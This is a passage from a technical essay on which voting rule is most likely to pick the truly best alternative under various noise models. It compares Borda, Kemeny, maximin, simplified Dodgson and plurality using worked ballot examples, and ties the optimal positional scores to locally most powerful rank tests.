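| 2^(−N) | 3.4 × 10^(−136) | 1/2 + 9 × 10^(−137) |
| 2/(N(N − 1)) | 9.9 × 10^(−6) | 0.5000025 |

The second bound is larger by a factor of about 10^130, but even at that bound the ballots give almost no information about which design is best. Suppose all ten voters put the same design first. It has 90 Borda points, 45 more than the average, so the probability that it is the best is about 0.1 · (1 + 45ε), or 10.0045 percent. Without any ballots, the probability would be 10 percent.

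Most votes would be less one-sided than this. When ballots are nearly random, the highest of the ten Borda scores is typically about 15 points above the average, so the Borda winner is the best design about 10.0015 percent of the time. Compared with choosing a design at random, this is one extra success in nearly 70,000 votes. Borda is optimal here, apart from how it breaks ties, but every rule, including one that always elects the Borda loser, picks the best design almost exactly one time in ten.

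For particular ballots, Borda can be optimal far beyond the guaranteed range. Condorcet's sixty voters give N = 180, and b leads by four points, so the better bound guarantees that b is the right choice up to p ≈ 0.50006. In fact, b remains the right choice up to the crossover at p = 0.556. For the nineteen judges, the guarantee ends at about 0.5002 and the actual crossover is at about 0.594.

A better proof could narrow this gap, but in a large electorate, no guarantee for every set of ballots can extend to a much larger ε. The examples with a one-point lead show that, with three alternatives, any such guarantee can hold only up to an ε of about 32/n² at most, or 0.000032 with 1,000 voters. At that ε, even a unanimous favorite would have only about a 34 percent chance of being the best alternative, compared with 33 percent for a random choice.

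### Does the high-noise case matter?

Young and the political scientist Bernard Grofman have pointed out that the choice of rule matters when noise is near p = 1/2. If voters are very accurate, most of them put the best alternative first, and any sensible rule will elect it. This argument responds to the objection that the theorem recommends Borda only when it makes no difference which rule we use. Procaccia and colleagues make the same argument and add that, in their simulations, Borda also performs well at practical noise levels.

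The first reply is only partly convincing, because the rules differ little both when voters are very accurate and when the ballots are almost random. The choice of rule matters most in between, where the ballots are informative but don't make the answer obvious. With 10 voters and 10 alternatives, p = 0.5000025 is well outside this middle range.

The simulations are better evidence, because they test this range directly. In one of them, with 10 voters, 10 alternatives and p = 0.55, Borda does almost exactly as well as the estimated optimum. There ε is 0.18, about 18,000 times the better of the two bounds, so the theorem can't explain this result by itself.

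A rough calculation suggests why Borda works so far outside the guaranteed range. The guarantee must hold even when one alternative beats another by a margin proportional to n while the Borda winner leads by a single point. Such combinations are rare when the ballots are nearly random, because margins and differences between Borda scores are then both typically about √n.

In the approximation for three alternatives, the left-hand side is then about √n and the right-hand side is at most about εn/8. Borda therefore usually elects the alternative most likely to be best when ε is well below 8/√n. This limit shrinks much more slowly than 32/n² as the number of voters grows. With 100 voters, it is 0.8 instead of 0.0032, although the approximation is no longer accurate for an ε that large.

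If x is just above y in the true ranking, the expected margin of x over y is about nε/2, while chance alone produces margins of about √n. The ballots start to be informative when these are similar in size, at an ε of about 2/√n. This is below the level at which the second-order term usually matters, so the first-order argument for Borda should often hold when the choice of rule makes a difference, though it fails for some ballots.

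This argument is heuristic. It assumes that the ballots really come from the noisy orders model, and it does not cover values of ε much larger than 2/√n. Still, it makes the theorem more useful than its bounds suggest, because the proof identifies the quantity that matters most when each ballot carries little information, and this can be the case even when the ballots together carry a fair amount.

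### From Borda to Kemeny

Procaccia and colleagues use the same expansion for the task of naming the k best alternatives in the correct order, rather than only the single best one. They derive rules that lie between Borda and Kemeny and are optimal for this task when the rankings are very noisy.

Suppose that we are considering the list a₁, a₂, ..., aₖ. We now average the disagreements over all the true rankings that start with this list. Contests between two alternatives outside the list cancel as before, because each order occurs in half of these rankings. All the other contests count. Every listed alternative is above every unlisted one, and the listed alternatives have a fixed order among themselves. The list with the fewest disagreements on average is the one with the highest value of

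B(a₁) + ... + B(aₖ) − (number of votes against the order within the list),

where the last term adds up n(aⱼ, aᵢ) for every pair with aᵢ listed before aⱼ.

If k = 1, there are no pairs within the list, and only the Borda score remains. If k = m, the list contains every alternative, so the sum of the Borda scores is the same for every order. We then minimize the number of disagreements, which is Kemeny's rule. As k grows, fewer contests cancel, and none do when k = m.

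In Condorcet's example with sixty voters, the best answers for k = 1 and k = 2 are inconsistent when the noise is high. The Borda scores are 52 for a, 66 for b and 62 for c, so b is the best choice for k = 1. For k = 2, the list c, b scores 62 + 66 − 29 = 99, because 29 voters prefer b to c, while the list b, c scores 66 + 62 − 31 = 97. So b is the most probable top alternative, but the most probable top two, in order, are c and then b. The answers differ because the second must also put b and c in the right order.

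With three alternatives, the first two places determine the third, so k = 2 already gives the Kemeny ranking. With four, the Kemeny ranking is given by k = 3, and k = 2 is a separate rule between it and k = 1. Suppose that all sixty voters put a new alternative d first and leave the others in the same order as before. For k = 2, the best list is d, b, because after d we again have to pick one of the other three. For k = 3, the best list is d, c, b. The first two places of the Kemeny ranking are therefore d, c, which is not the best list of two.

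Kemeny's rule comes in because the list is ordered. If we only want the set of the k best alternatives, in any order, we also average over the orders inside the set. The contests between its members then cancel too, and the optimal set consists of the k alternatives with the highest Borda scores. This set is also the most likely to contain the single best alternative. When the noise is high, a laboratory that can build and test three designs should therefore take the top three by Borda score, whether it wants to find the best design or the three best.

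These intermediate rules are also easier to compute than Kemeny's when k is small. With ten alternatives and k = 3, there are 720 lists to check, compared with 3,628,800 complete rankings. For any fixed k, the number of lists grows only as a power of m. Procaccia and colleagues suggest using such a rule to combine the results of several search engines, since few users look beyond the first fifty results. Kemeny's rule would also take into account the order of all the later results, which can change the ones it puts at the top.

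## Which alternative is most likely best when voters are more accurate

At p = 0.99, γ is about 0.01, so each additional disagreement with the votes makes a ranking about a hundred times less likely to be the true one. Unlike in the high-noise case, the weights are no longer nearly equal. When p is close enough to 1, the ranking with the fewest disagreements outweighs all the others combined, so its top alternative is the most likely to be best. Procaccia and colleagues proved that in the low-noise limit every optimal choice is at the top of a Kemeny ranking.

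p is close enough to 1 when γ is below 1/(m − 1)!. Suppose that the best-fitting ranking with a on top has k disagreements, and that every ranking with b on top has at least k + 1. The total weight for a is then at least γ^k. The total for b is at most (m − 1)! · γ^(k+1), because only (m − 1)! rankings start with b. This is less than γ^k when γ is below the threshold, so a is ahead. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) uses the slightly stricter threshold 1/m!.

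With three alternatives, p above 2/3 is enough, and with four, p above 6/7. With ten, p has to exceed 0.999997. These thresholds don't depend on the number of voters, whereas the high-noise threshold moves toward 1/2 as voters are added.

If two alternatives both head a Kemeny ranking, the next-best rankings decide between them. In the procedure Elkind and Shah describe, each alternative gets a list of the disagreement counts for all rankings that start with it, in increasing order. The alternative with the smaller number at the first place where the lists differ is more likely to be best. In their example with eight voters, the list for a is 14, 18, 20, 20, 22, 26 and the list for c is 14, 18, 18, 22, 22, 26, so c wins at the third place.

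### Condorcet winners

The threshold 1/(m − 1)! is much stricter than necessary when there is a Condorcet winner. A short argument that isn't in either paper shows that a Condorcet winner is the alternative most likely to be best whenever p is at least 2/3, for any number of voters and alternatives.

Let c be the Condorcet winner, and take a true ranking that puts j alternatives above c. Move c to the top and leave the others in order. This reverses j pairs, and each reversal removes at least one disagreement, because a majority prefers c in every pair. The original ranking therefore had at most γ^j times the weight of the new one. Each ranking with c on top comes from m − 1 others in this way, one for each j from 1 to m − 1. So all the rankings that don't start with c have, in total, at most γ + γ² + ... + γ^(m−1) times the weight of those that do. That sum is less than γ/(1 − γ), which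 gives

Pr(c is best | ballots) > 1 − γ.

At p = 2/3, γ is 1/2, and c is more likely to be best than all its rivals together.

If c beats every other alternative by at least g votes, we can replace γ with γ^g. A lower p is then enough:

| p | Smallest margin that guarantees the Condorcet winner is the right choice |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 18 |
| 0.55 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 2 |
| 0.667 | 1 |

Condorcet's sixty voters gave c a margin of two over each rival, so at p = 0.6 the formula gives a lower bound of 56 percent on the probability that c is best. The actual probability is 61 percent.

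No bound below 2/3 works for every election. Suppose that five of nine judges submit cbde and the other four submit bdec. A majority puts c first, but four judges put it last, and all nine rank b above d and e. At p = 0.625, b is best with probability 53 percent and c with 46 percent. This is because bcde, bdce and bdec all fit the votes fairly well, while cbde is the only good fit with c on top. With more alternatives, there are more rankings with b on top that fit fairly well, and examples of this kind exist for every p below 2/3.

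Azari Soufiani and colleagues found similar examples for p below about 0.586 and left open whether any exist for higher p. Their construction uses an even number of voters, so the narrowest majority is two votes. Using majorities of one vote extends the examples up to p = 2/3, and the argument above rules them out for p of 2/3 or more.

Maximin, Copeland, Kemeny and Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule all elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Above p = 2/3, that winner is also the alternative most likely to be best, so these rules can differ from each other or from the optimum only when there is no Condorcet winner. Borda can fail to elect the Condorcet winner even when p is above 2/3.

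### Young's case for maximin

Young concluded that maximin is the optimal rule when p is near 1. The calculation behind this conclusion, which he also used to argue for Borda, allows the truth to be cyclic. Azari Soufiani and colleagues note that he gave formulas only for three alternatives, and Xia later confirmed that those formulas belong to this cyclic model.

In that model, the probability that a is best is a product with one factor, 1/(1 + γ^(margin of a over x)), for each opponent x. When γ is small, a win contributes a factor close to 1, and a defeat by k votes contributes a factor of about γ^k. Multiplying the factors adds up the exponents, so apart from ties the probability is about

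γ^(total margin of a's defeats).

In the low-noise limit, the alternative most likely to be best is therefore the one with the smallest total margin of defeats. Elkind and Shah point out that this is Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule, which he proposed as an easily computed substitute for Dodgson's rule.

With three alternatives in a majority cycle, each one loses exactly once. Its largest defeat is therefore its total defeat, so maximin and simplified Dodgson agree. Kemeny agrees too, because it breaks the cycle at the narrowest majority and puts the alternative that lost there on top. Allowing the true pairwise comparisons to form a cycle doesn't change the result, since both models give the three alternatives the same relative probabilities. Borda can disagree, as Condorcet's sixty-voter example shows, although Elkind and Shah remark that it always agrees when there are three alternatives.

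With four alternatives, one of them can lose several contests narrowly, and maximin counts only the worst. Here is an example with sixteen voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | abdc |
| 2 | adcb |
| 2 | acbd |
| 3 | bdca |
| 3 | dcba |
| 3 | cbda |

Seven voters rank a first and nine rank it last, so b, c and d each beat a by two votes. Those three alternatives form a cycle, in which c beats b by four votes, d beats c by six and b beats d by six.

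| Rule | a | b | c | d | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin (smallest pairwise count) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | a |
| Copeland (contests won) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | b, c and d tie |
| Simplified Dodgson (total margin of defeats) | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | b |
| Kemeny (fewest disagreements) | 47 | 41 | 43 | 43 | b |
| Borda (points) | 21 | 26 | 24 | 25 | b |

Maximin elects a, which loses to every other alternative. Under noisy orders, b is the most likely to be best at every p, and a is the least likely. At p = 0.6, the probability of being best is 49 percent for b, 24 percent for d, 22 percent for c and 5 percent for a. At p = 0.9, it is 98 percent for b and about two in a million for a.

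Young's own formula doesn't favor a either. At low noise, it gives b a weight of about γ⁴ and the others about γ⁶. His conclusion is correct for three alternatives but fails for four or more under both models, because the size of the largest defeat doesn't determine the probability.

### If the truth itself can be cyclic

Elkind and Shah treated the cyclic model as a plausible description of some decisions. If quality has several dimensions, one design may be better than a second on most of them, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. They also let voters submit cyclic comparisons, so a voter whose comparisons form a cycle doesn't have to start over. Azari Soufiani and colleagues independently proposed a similar model in which the ballots are rankings.

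The product formula also applies to ranked ballots, provided that voters could have submitted cycles and happened not to. Elkind and Shah observe that if voters had to restart after a cycle, the normalizing constant Z would depend on what the truth is, and the simple product formula would no longer hold.

At low noise, the two models differ only in how they treat the contests among the other alternatives. Start with the majority's preference in every pair, and count the cost of a true ranking as the total margin of the majorities it contradicts. Elkind and Shah show that, for the cheapest ranking with a on top,

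cost = total margin of a's defeats + cheapest way to break the cycles among the others.

Simplified Dodgson minimizes the first term alone, while Kemeny minimizes the sum. With three alternatives, the other two can't form a cycle, so the second term is zero. With four, the second term can be large enough to make the two rules pick different alternatives. Suppose a still loses to b, c and d by two votes each, but c now beats b by eight, d beats c by ten and b beats d by ten. Twenty-eight voters can produce these margins.

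| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total margin of defeats | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of breaking cycles among the others | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 14 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Simplified Dodgson elects a, even though a loses every contest, while Kemeny and Borda elect b. At p = 0.9, the probability that a is best is about two in a million under either model. The probability that b is best is 98 percent if the truth is a ranking, but only about two in a hundred million if the truth can be cyclic, because b, c and d then almost certainly form a true cycle. Under the cyclic model, a is the most likely to be best only because there is almost certainly no best alternative. A laboratory that believed this model would have to decide what it wants when no design is best.

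Condorcet winners also do worse under the cyclic model. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that at any fixed p, however high, a Condorcet winner can fail to be the most likely best alternative if there are enough alternatives. Suppose that c beats every opponent by two votes, while b loses only to c and beats all the others overwhelmingly. After each narrow win, there is still some chance that c is truly worse than that opponent, and under the cyclic model these events are independent. At p = 0.9, b becomes more likely than c to be best once there are 361 alternatives. If the truth is a ranking, the argument above shows that c is still best with probability at least 1 − γ², which is almost 99 percent.

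Two alternatives can be tied under one model but not under another, whatever the noise level. When three voters submit abcd, dabc and cdba, d is more likely than a to be best under noisy orders at every p. Under a cyclic truth, a and d are tied at every p, because each wins two contests by one vote and loses one by one vote. Borda and simplified Dodgson also tie them, while Kemeny elects d alone. Under noisy orders, d's lead grows with p. The chance of being best is 31 percent for d and 29 percent for a at p = 0.6, and 69 percent for d and 21 percent for a at p = 0.9.

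To see how often the models differ in practice, Elkind and Shah generated ballots from the noisy orders model, with five or seven voters, five or seven alternatives and 5,000 elections at each of ten noise levels. They measured the difference between two sets of winners as the share of their combined members that are in only one set. On average, the two models' low-noise rules differed by less than 0.15 and their high-noise rules by less than 0.03. Examples like the one with twenty-eight voters are therefore rare in small elections, at least when the truth is a ranking.

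They also proved that the simplified Dodgson winner's cost is never more than twice the Kemeny winner's. Let a be the simplified Dodgson winner and b the Kemeny winner. Then a's defeats total no more than b's. The cost of breaking the cycles among the alternatives other than a is at most b's defeats plus the cost of breaking the cycles that remain once b is also removed. The sum of these two amounts is at most twice b's cost. For Borda, the worst-case factor is four.

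A worst-case guarantee of approximating the Kemeny score within a factor of two does not ensure a good chance of finding the best alternative, because the score appears in the exponent of a ranking's likelihood. In the example with twenty-eight voters, a's Kemeny score is 14 and b's is 8, well within the guarantee, but at p = 0.9 the difference of six makes a's best ranking about half a million times less likely than b's.

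### How hard the optimum is to compute

Procaccia and colleagues used the low-noise limit to prove that finding the most likely best alternative is NP-hard. When p is close enough to 1, any method that finds this alternative also finds the top of a Kemeny ranking, a task that is itself NP-hard.

The problem remains hard when p is lower. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved that it is hard at every fixed noise level, even if we only want to know which of two given alternatives is more likely to be best. They prove this by copying the ballots, since using t copies of each has the same effect as changing the noise parameter from γ to γ^t. With ten alternatives and p = 0.6, 38 copies are enough to bring γ^t below 1/10!, where Kemeny's rule determines which alternative is more likely to be best. A method that worked quickly at p = 0.6 could therefore solve Kemeny's problem quickly too.

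Computing the Borda winner, by contrast, takes only one addition per ballot and alternative. The exact optimum is also easy to compute under a cyclic truth, because the product has only m − 1 factors for each alternative.

Under noisy orders, we can still compute the exact answer for a short list without going through the rankings one by one. We can build the total weight of all orders of a set of alternatives from the totals for its subsets, by choosing which member comes first and looking up the total for the rest. With 20 alternatives there are about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, but this method needs only about ten million terms. Each further alternative roughly doubles the work, so the method is impractical for hundreds of designs.

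### When nobody knows p

All these results assume we know p, but in most elections nobody does. We could estimate p from the ballots and use the best rule for that value, but Elkind and Shah object that a wrong estimate can lead to the wrong choice. They propose a rule that returns every alternative that is optimal for at least one γ between 0 and 1. If the noisy orders model is correct, this set always contains the most likely best alternative for the true p.

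For Condorcet's sixty voters, the rule returns b and c, because the alternative most likely to be best changes from b to c at p = 0.556. For the nineteen judges it returns a and b, and for the sixteen voters in the maximin example it returns only b. Under a cyclic truth, the set it returns is easy to compute by finding every γ at which two alternatives are equally likely to be best and checking one value between each pair of neighboring γs.

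If the set has two members, one way to choose between them is to give p a prior as well and average over it. Z now matters because it changes with γ. With a uniform prior on p between 1/2 and 1, and given Condorcet's sixty ballots, b is best with probability 45 percent and c with probability 44 percent, so the ballots don't settle the choice.

Such cases seem to be in the minority. In Elkind and Shah's simulations, the rule returned a single alternative more than 80 percent of the time at every noise level, and fewer than 1.3 alternatives on average. When it returns one alternative, that alternative is optimal in both limits, so it is a Borda winner and also comes first in a Kemeny ranking. Apart from ties, Borda therefore made the best possible choice in more than 80 percent of these elections, whatever p was. In the rest, Borda may still have made the best choice, depending on which side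 of the crossover the true p lay. The simulations cover only five or seven voters and alternatives, so the share could differ in larger elections.

Accurate voters rarely submit the ballots on which Borda would be a bad choice at high p. At p = 0.7, given Condorcet's sixty ballots, the probability of being the best alternative is 82 percent for c and 18 percent for b. But sixty voters with p = 0.7 would order about 48 of the 180 pairs wrongly, give or take six or seven, and these ballots contain at least 81 errors whichever ranking is true. Similarly, the sixteen voters in the maximin example would make five or six errors in total at p = 0.9, but their ballots contain at least 41 whichever ranking is true.

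## Other noise models and the scores they make optimal under high noise

In the noisy orders model, a judge who misplaces the best design is more likely to put it second than last. Suppose instead that the judges rank well but the laboratory often mixes up the sample labels. The best design is then as likely to end up last as second, so second place is no better evidence of quality than last place. With enough noise of this kind, the optimal rule is plurality. High noise favors rules that give points for positions, but the number of points each position should get depends on the kind of errors in the rankings.

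### Why the optimal rule scores positions

Let ε measure how informative the votes are. At ε = 0, every vote has probability 1/m! whatever the truth is. A smooth noise model then has the form

Pr(v | R) = (1/m!) · (1 + ε · g(v, R)) + terms of order ε²,

where g is positive for the votes that become more common as voters become more accurate. In noisy orders, g is the average number of misordered pairs, m(m − 1)/4, minus the number that v misorders. We also assume that the model treats the alternatives alike, so that renaming them in both the vote and the true ranking leaves the probability unchanged.

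If voters are independent, then to first order in ε, the probability of the ballots given R is proportional to 1 plus ε times the sum of g(v, R) over the ballots. To find how likely a is to be best, we average over the rankings R that start with a. Each ballot v then contributes the average of g(v, R) over those rankings.

This average depends only on the position of a in v. If a is third on two ballots, renaming the other alternatives turns one ballot into the other and only permutes the rankings that start with a, so the average is the same for both. The same argument works if a is third on one ballot and b is third on another. We can therefore write the average as s₁ for first place, s₂ for second place and so on. To first order, the alternative with the highest total score is the most likely to be best.

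The rest of the proof is the same as Procaccia and colleagues' proof for noisy orders. For fixed n and m and small enough ε, the second-order terms can only break ties.

The scores also have a simple meaning. If we fix the true ranking and add up the probabilities of all votes that put the best alternative in place k, we get

Pr(a voter puts the best alternative in place k) ≈ (1/m) · (1 + ε · sₖ).

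The optimal score for a place is therefore proportional to how much more often than chance voters put the true best alternative there. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the winner. So Borda is optimal under high noise exactly when the probability that a voter puts the best alternative in a given place falls in equal steps from first place to last.

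Any list of scores can arise in this way. For scores sₖ that average zero, one suitable model gives every vote that puts the best alternative in place k the probability (1 + ε · sₖ)/m!. The scores are all equal if judges remember only the circular order of the designs, so that abc, bca and cab are equally likely when abc is true. The first-order term then doesn't help identify the best design.

### The three-alternative case

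Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, study noise models in which a vote becomes less likely as its distance from the true ranking grows. In noisy orders, the distance is the number of misordered pairs. We can keep the formula γ^distance and change the distance. If the true ranking is abc, the six votes have the following distances from it:

| Vote | Place of a | Misordered pairs (Kendall) | Squared rank differences | Absolute rank differences (footrule) | Largest rank difference | Misplaced items (Hamming) | Swaps of any two items (Cayley) |
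|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| acb | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| bac | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| cab | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| bca | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| cba | 3 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The score for each place comes from the average distance over the two votes that rank a in that place. A lower average means a higher score. In the next table, the scores run from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

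| Noise model | Average distance with a first, second, last | Optimal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Misordered pairs | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 1/2, 0 (Borda) |
| Squared rank differences | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 1/2, 0 (Borda) |
| Absolute rank differences | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 1/3, 0 |
| Largest rank difference | 0.5, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1/3, 0 |
| Misplaced items | 1, 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 0, 0 (plurality) |
| Swaps of any two items | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 0, 0 (plurality) |
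| Plackett-Luce (successive choice) | – | 1, 2/3, 0 |

A noise model based on squared rank differences gives equally spaced scores for any number of alternatives. Under this model, Borda is optimal at every noise level, not only when the noise is high.

With absolute differences and three alternatives, a drop from first to second place loses more points than a drop from second to last. Each drop moves the best design one place further from its true position, but the displacements of b and c add up to an average of 1 when the best design is first and 2 when it is second or third, so they grow only at the first drop. With m alternatives, the steps between scores are proportional to m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 1. Four alternatives get 6, 3, 1 and 0 points, and ten get 45, 36, 28 and so on.

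Noise models that measure distance by counting misplaced items or swaps make plurality optimal under high noise, for any number of alternatives. Neither distance depends on how far an item has moved, so when the best design isn't ranked first, its position doesn't matter. Plurality is also optimal if a few judges know the true ranking and the rest guess at random, because the experts all put the best design first and the guessers put it in each position equally often. Pivato (2011), in *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, gives the simplest version, in which each voter names one outcome and all the wrong outcomes are equally likely.

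In the Plackett-Luce model, a voter chooses the first place from all the alternatives, the second place from those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing an alternative is proportional to its weight. Write the weights as e^θ, with every θ close to zero. When r alternatives remain, the log-probability of choosing one of them is about −log r, plus its own θ, minus the average θ of all r. An alternative in place k is part of this average at every choice up to and including its own, so its θ has the coefficient

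1 − 1/m − 1/(m − 1) − ... − 1/(m − k + 1).

For three alternatives, the coefficients are 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6, which become 1, 2/3 and 0 after rescaling. An alternative finishes last only if the voter passes it over every time, so a last place is strong evidence against it. If voters instead choose the worst alternative first and work up, the scores are 1, 1/3 and 0, because an alternative now finishes first only if the voter never picks it as the worst of those remaining.

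These differences can change the winner. For the nineteen judges, design b wins whenever a second place is worth more than 1/7 of a first place, and otherwise c wins. So when the noise is high, the judges should build b under every model in the table except the two that lead to plurality. The two sets of sixty ballots with Condorcet's pairwise counts are more sensitive:

| Value of a second place | 23 abc, 6 bac, 31 cba | 23 acb, 6 bac, 23 bca, 8 cba |
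|---|---|---|
| 0 | c | b |
| 1/3 | c | b |
| 1/2 | b | b |
| 2/3 | b | c |

Of these rules, only Borda has to elect the same alternative from both sets.

### When distant pairs are easier to compare

The noisy orders model gives every comparison the same accuracy p. *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation* (Truchon 2006) uses a model from Truchon's earlier work with Drissi-Bakhkhat, in which accuracy increases with the distance between two alternatives in the true ranking. A judge is more likely to confuse two good alternatives than a good one with a bad one. For alternatives k places apart, the log-odds of a correct comparison are α + β(k − 1).

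This change doesn't affect the high-noise result. Suppose that a is best, and average over all orders of the others. Each alternative that a voter puts above a is then equally likely to be 1, 2, ..., m − 1 places below a in truth, so each one costs a the same amount on average. Comparisons between the other alternatives still cancel, because each distance occurs equally often in both orders. Borda is therefore optimal under high noise however the log-odds vary with distance, as long as a correct comparison is more likely than an incorrect one. (Truchon's own theorem is about the most likely full ranking, which is the Borda ranking if α = β.)

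The result for noisy orders therefore extends beyond its formula to any model in which voters rank by comparing pairs and their accuracy depends only on how far apart the alternatives are. The footrule and Plackett-Luce models produce other scores because their errors don't come from separate pairwise comparisons.

### True quality plus random error

Another approach assumes that a judge perceives each design's true quality plus a random error and ranks the designs by perceived quality. Early work by Thurstone and Spearman assumed normal errors, according to *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023). John Yellott later noticed that errors with an extreme value distribution, which has one long tail, produce exactly the Plackett-Luce model.

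High noise now means that the designs' qualities are close together compared with the size of the errors. Let f be the probability density of the errors, and let ψ = −f′/f. This function measures how much more likely an observation becomes if the design's quality is slightly higher. If all qualities θ are close to zero, the probability of a vote is approximately

(1/m!) · (1 + c₁ · θ(first) + c₂ · θ(second) + ... + cₘ · θ(last)),

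where cₖ is the expected value of ψ at the k-th highest of m independent errors. The coefficients add up to zero. Averaging over the order of the alternatives other than a therefore leaves cₖ times the difference between the best quality and the average of the rest. This difference is the same for every place, so the optimal scores are the cₖ, however the qualities are spaced.

For logistic errors, ψ = 2F − 1, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors. The values of F at m random errors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so when sorted, their expected values are equally spaced. Logistic errors therefore make Borda optimal under high noise for any number of alternatives. The logistic error model is easy to confuse with the Plackett-Luce model, in which the difference between two errors is logistic but the errors themselves are not.

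For normal errors, ψ(x) = x, and the score for k-th place is the expected value of the k-th highest of m standard normal variables. Dansie (1988) sets out this expansion in *The Analysis of Permutations*; Robert Henery had derived it earlier for horse races. With three alternatives, the scores are 0.85, 0 and −0.85, so Borda is optimal. The same is true for every smooth symmetric error distribution whose scores favor first place over last, because symmetry makes the middle score zero. With four alternatives, normal errors give scores of about 1.03, 0.30, −0.30 and −1.03. The gaps between adjacent scores are 0.73, 0.59 and 0.73, so Borda is no longer exactly optimal.

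| Error distribution | Optimal scores for four alternatives |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| Normal | 1, 0.64, 0.36, 0 |
| Uniform | 1, 0.50, 0.50, 0 |
| Cauchy | 1, 0.77, 0.23, 0 |
| Extreme value (Plackett-Luce) | 1, 0.82, 0.55, 0 |

With uniform errors, a small difference in quality shows up only at the two ends of the range, so only first and last places count. The Cauchy distribution has very heavy tails, so an extremely good impression is mostly due to a large error. With Cauchy errors and six alternatives, a second place is better evidence of quality than a first place. It scores 0.60 and a first place scores 0.54, so a rule that always gives more points for a higher place cannot be optimal.

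Similar scores arise when the goal is to maximize the voters' total utility, without assuming that any alternative is truly best. *Optimal Voting* (2026) proves that, for large electorates, the best positional scores for this goal are the expected values of a voter's sorted utilities. Equally spaced scores are therefore optimal if utilities are uniformly distributed, as Boutilier and colleagues showed. Uniform errors don't make equally spaced scores optimal for finding the best alternative, because the optimal scores in that problem depend on ψ rather than on the error itself.

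### The connection with rank tests

Statisticians use the same scores to test whether one group of observations tends to be higher than another. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test pools the two groups, ranks all the observations and adds up the ranks of the first group. Suppose all designs except a are equally good. Each ballot is then a two-group comparison, with one observation for a and m − 1 for the others. Up to a constant, the Wilcoxon statistic is the number of designs that a beats, which is a's Borda score on that ballot. Summing over the ballots gives a's total Borda score.

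More general versions of these tests replace the ranks with other scores. Akritas and Johnson define the exact scores as expected values of a chosen function at the sorted observations, and note that these are usually hard to compute. They name the logistic and exponential scores as exceptions. The logistic scores are the Borda scores, and the exponential scores are those of the Plackett-Luce model, apart from a change of sign when we rank from the highest value instead of the lowest.

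A rank test is locally most powerful if, among all rank tests with the same false-alarm rate, it is the most likely to detect a very small difference. We find it by differentiating the probability of each ranking at the point where the groups are equal. The high-noise limit uses the same calculation, so the same scores appear. Capon (1961), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Certain Locally Most Powerful Rank Tests*, proved that these tests are also efficient in large samples and applied the result to normal, exponential and Cauchy populations.

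The test checks whether a differs from the rest, while a voting rule is used to choose the best of m candidates. But under high noise, the voting rule computes the test's statistic for each candidate and elects the one with the highest value.

### The cost of using the wrong scores

Choosing slightly wrong scores may not matter much. Suppose the optimal scores are sₖ but we use wₖ, with the mean subtracted from each list. To first order, the best alternative's expected lead over the average of the others is proportional to n · ε · Σ wₖsₖ, while the random variation in its score is proportional to √(n · Σ wₖ²). The number of voters needed for a given ratio of lead to random variation is therefore inversely proportional to the squared correlation between the two lists. If the squared correlation is 0.75, for example, 100 voters give the same ratio as 75 voters would with the optimal scores.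 In *Locally most powerful rank tests of independence for copula models* (2005), the efficiency of a rank test relative to the best one is also a squared correlation.

| Noise model | Borda, 3 alternatives | Borda, 10 alternatives | Plurality, 3 alternatives | Plurality, 10 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy orders or logistic errors | 100% | 100% | 75% | 27% |
| Normal errors | 100% | 99% | 75% | 33% |
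| Absolute rank differences | 96% | 94% | 89% | 41% |
| Plackett-Luce | 96% | 87% | 57% | 13% |
| Misplaced items or swaps | 75% | 27% | 100% | 100% |

Borda loses little efficiency under most of these models. With normal errors, its efficiency falls as the number of alternatives grows, but never below 3/π, or about 95 percent, which is also the efficiency of the Wilcoxon test for normal data. The large losses come from using Borda when plurality is optimal, or plurality when Borda is optimal. Either mistake reduces efficiency to 3/(m + 1) for m alternatives. With ten alternatives, this is equivalent to discarding almost three quarters of the ballots.

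These percentages measure the lead over the average of the other alternatives, so they don't generally translate directly into the chance of electing the best one. They have a direct meaning in the random-error models when the electorate is large and noise is high, because changing the scores rescales every alternative's expected lead by the same factor. With misplaced items, the second-best design can be a closer rival under Borda than the average suggests, so Borda may do even worse than 27 percent implies.

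### What evidence would decide between the models?

The most direct evidence would come from votes on questions with known answers. A laboratory could ask its judges to rank designs that it has already built and tested, and count how often they put the best one first, second and so on. Under high noise, these frequencies are the optimal scores, up to rescaling. Borda is therefore optimal if the frequencies fall in equal steps from first place to last, and plurality isn't optimal if the judges put the best design second clearly more often than last.

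Telling which rule is optimal takes many votes, because when the noise is high, each alternative takes each position with a frequency close to 1/m. Suppose there are three designs and judges put the best one first 13 percentage points more often than last. They would put it second 33.3 percent of the time if Borda is optimal, 29 percent if plurality is optimal and 34.8 percent under Plackett-Luce. We need about 470 votes to separate Borda from plurality by two standard errors, and more than 4,000 to separate it from Plackett-Luce. That last distinction is hardly worth the effort, since getting it wrong wastes less than 4 percent of the ballots.

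We could also choose the scores that work best on known cases, without using a noise model. *Optimizing positional scoring rules for rank aggregation* (2016) formulates this as finding the positional scoring rule that best fits the input.

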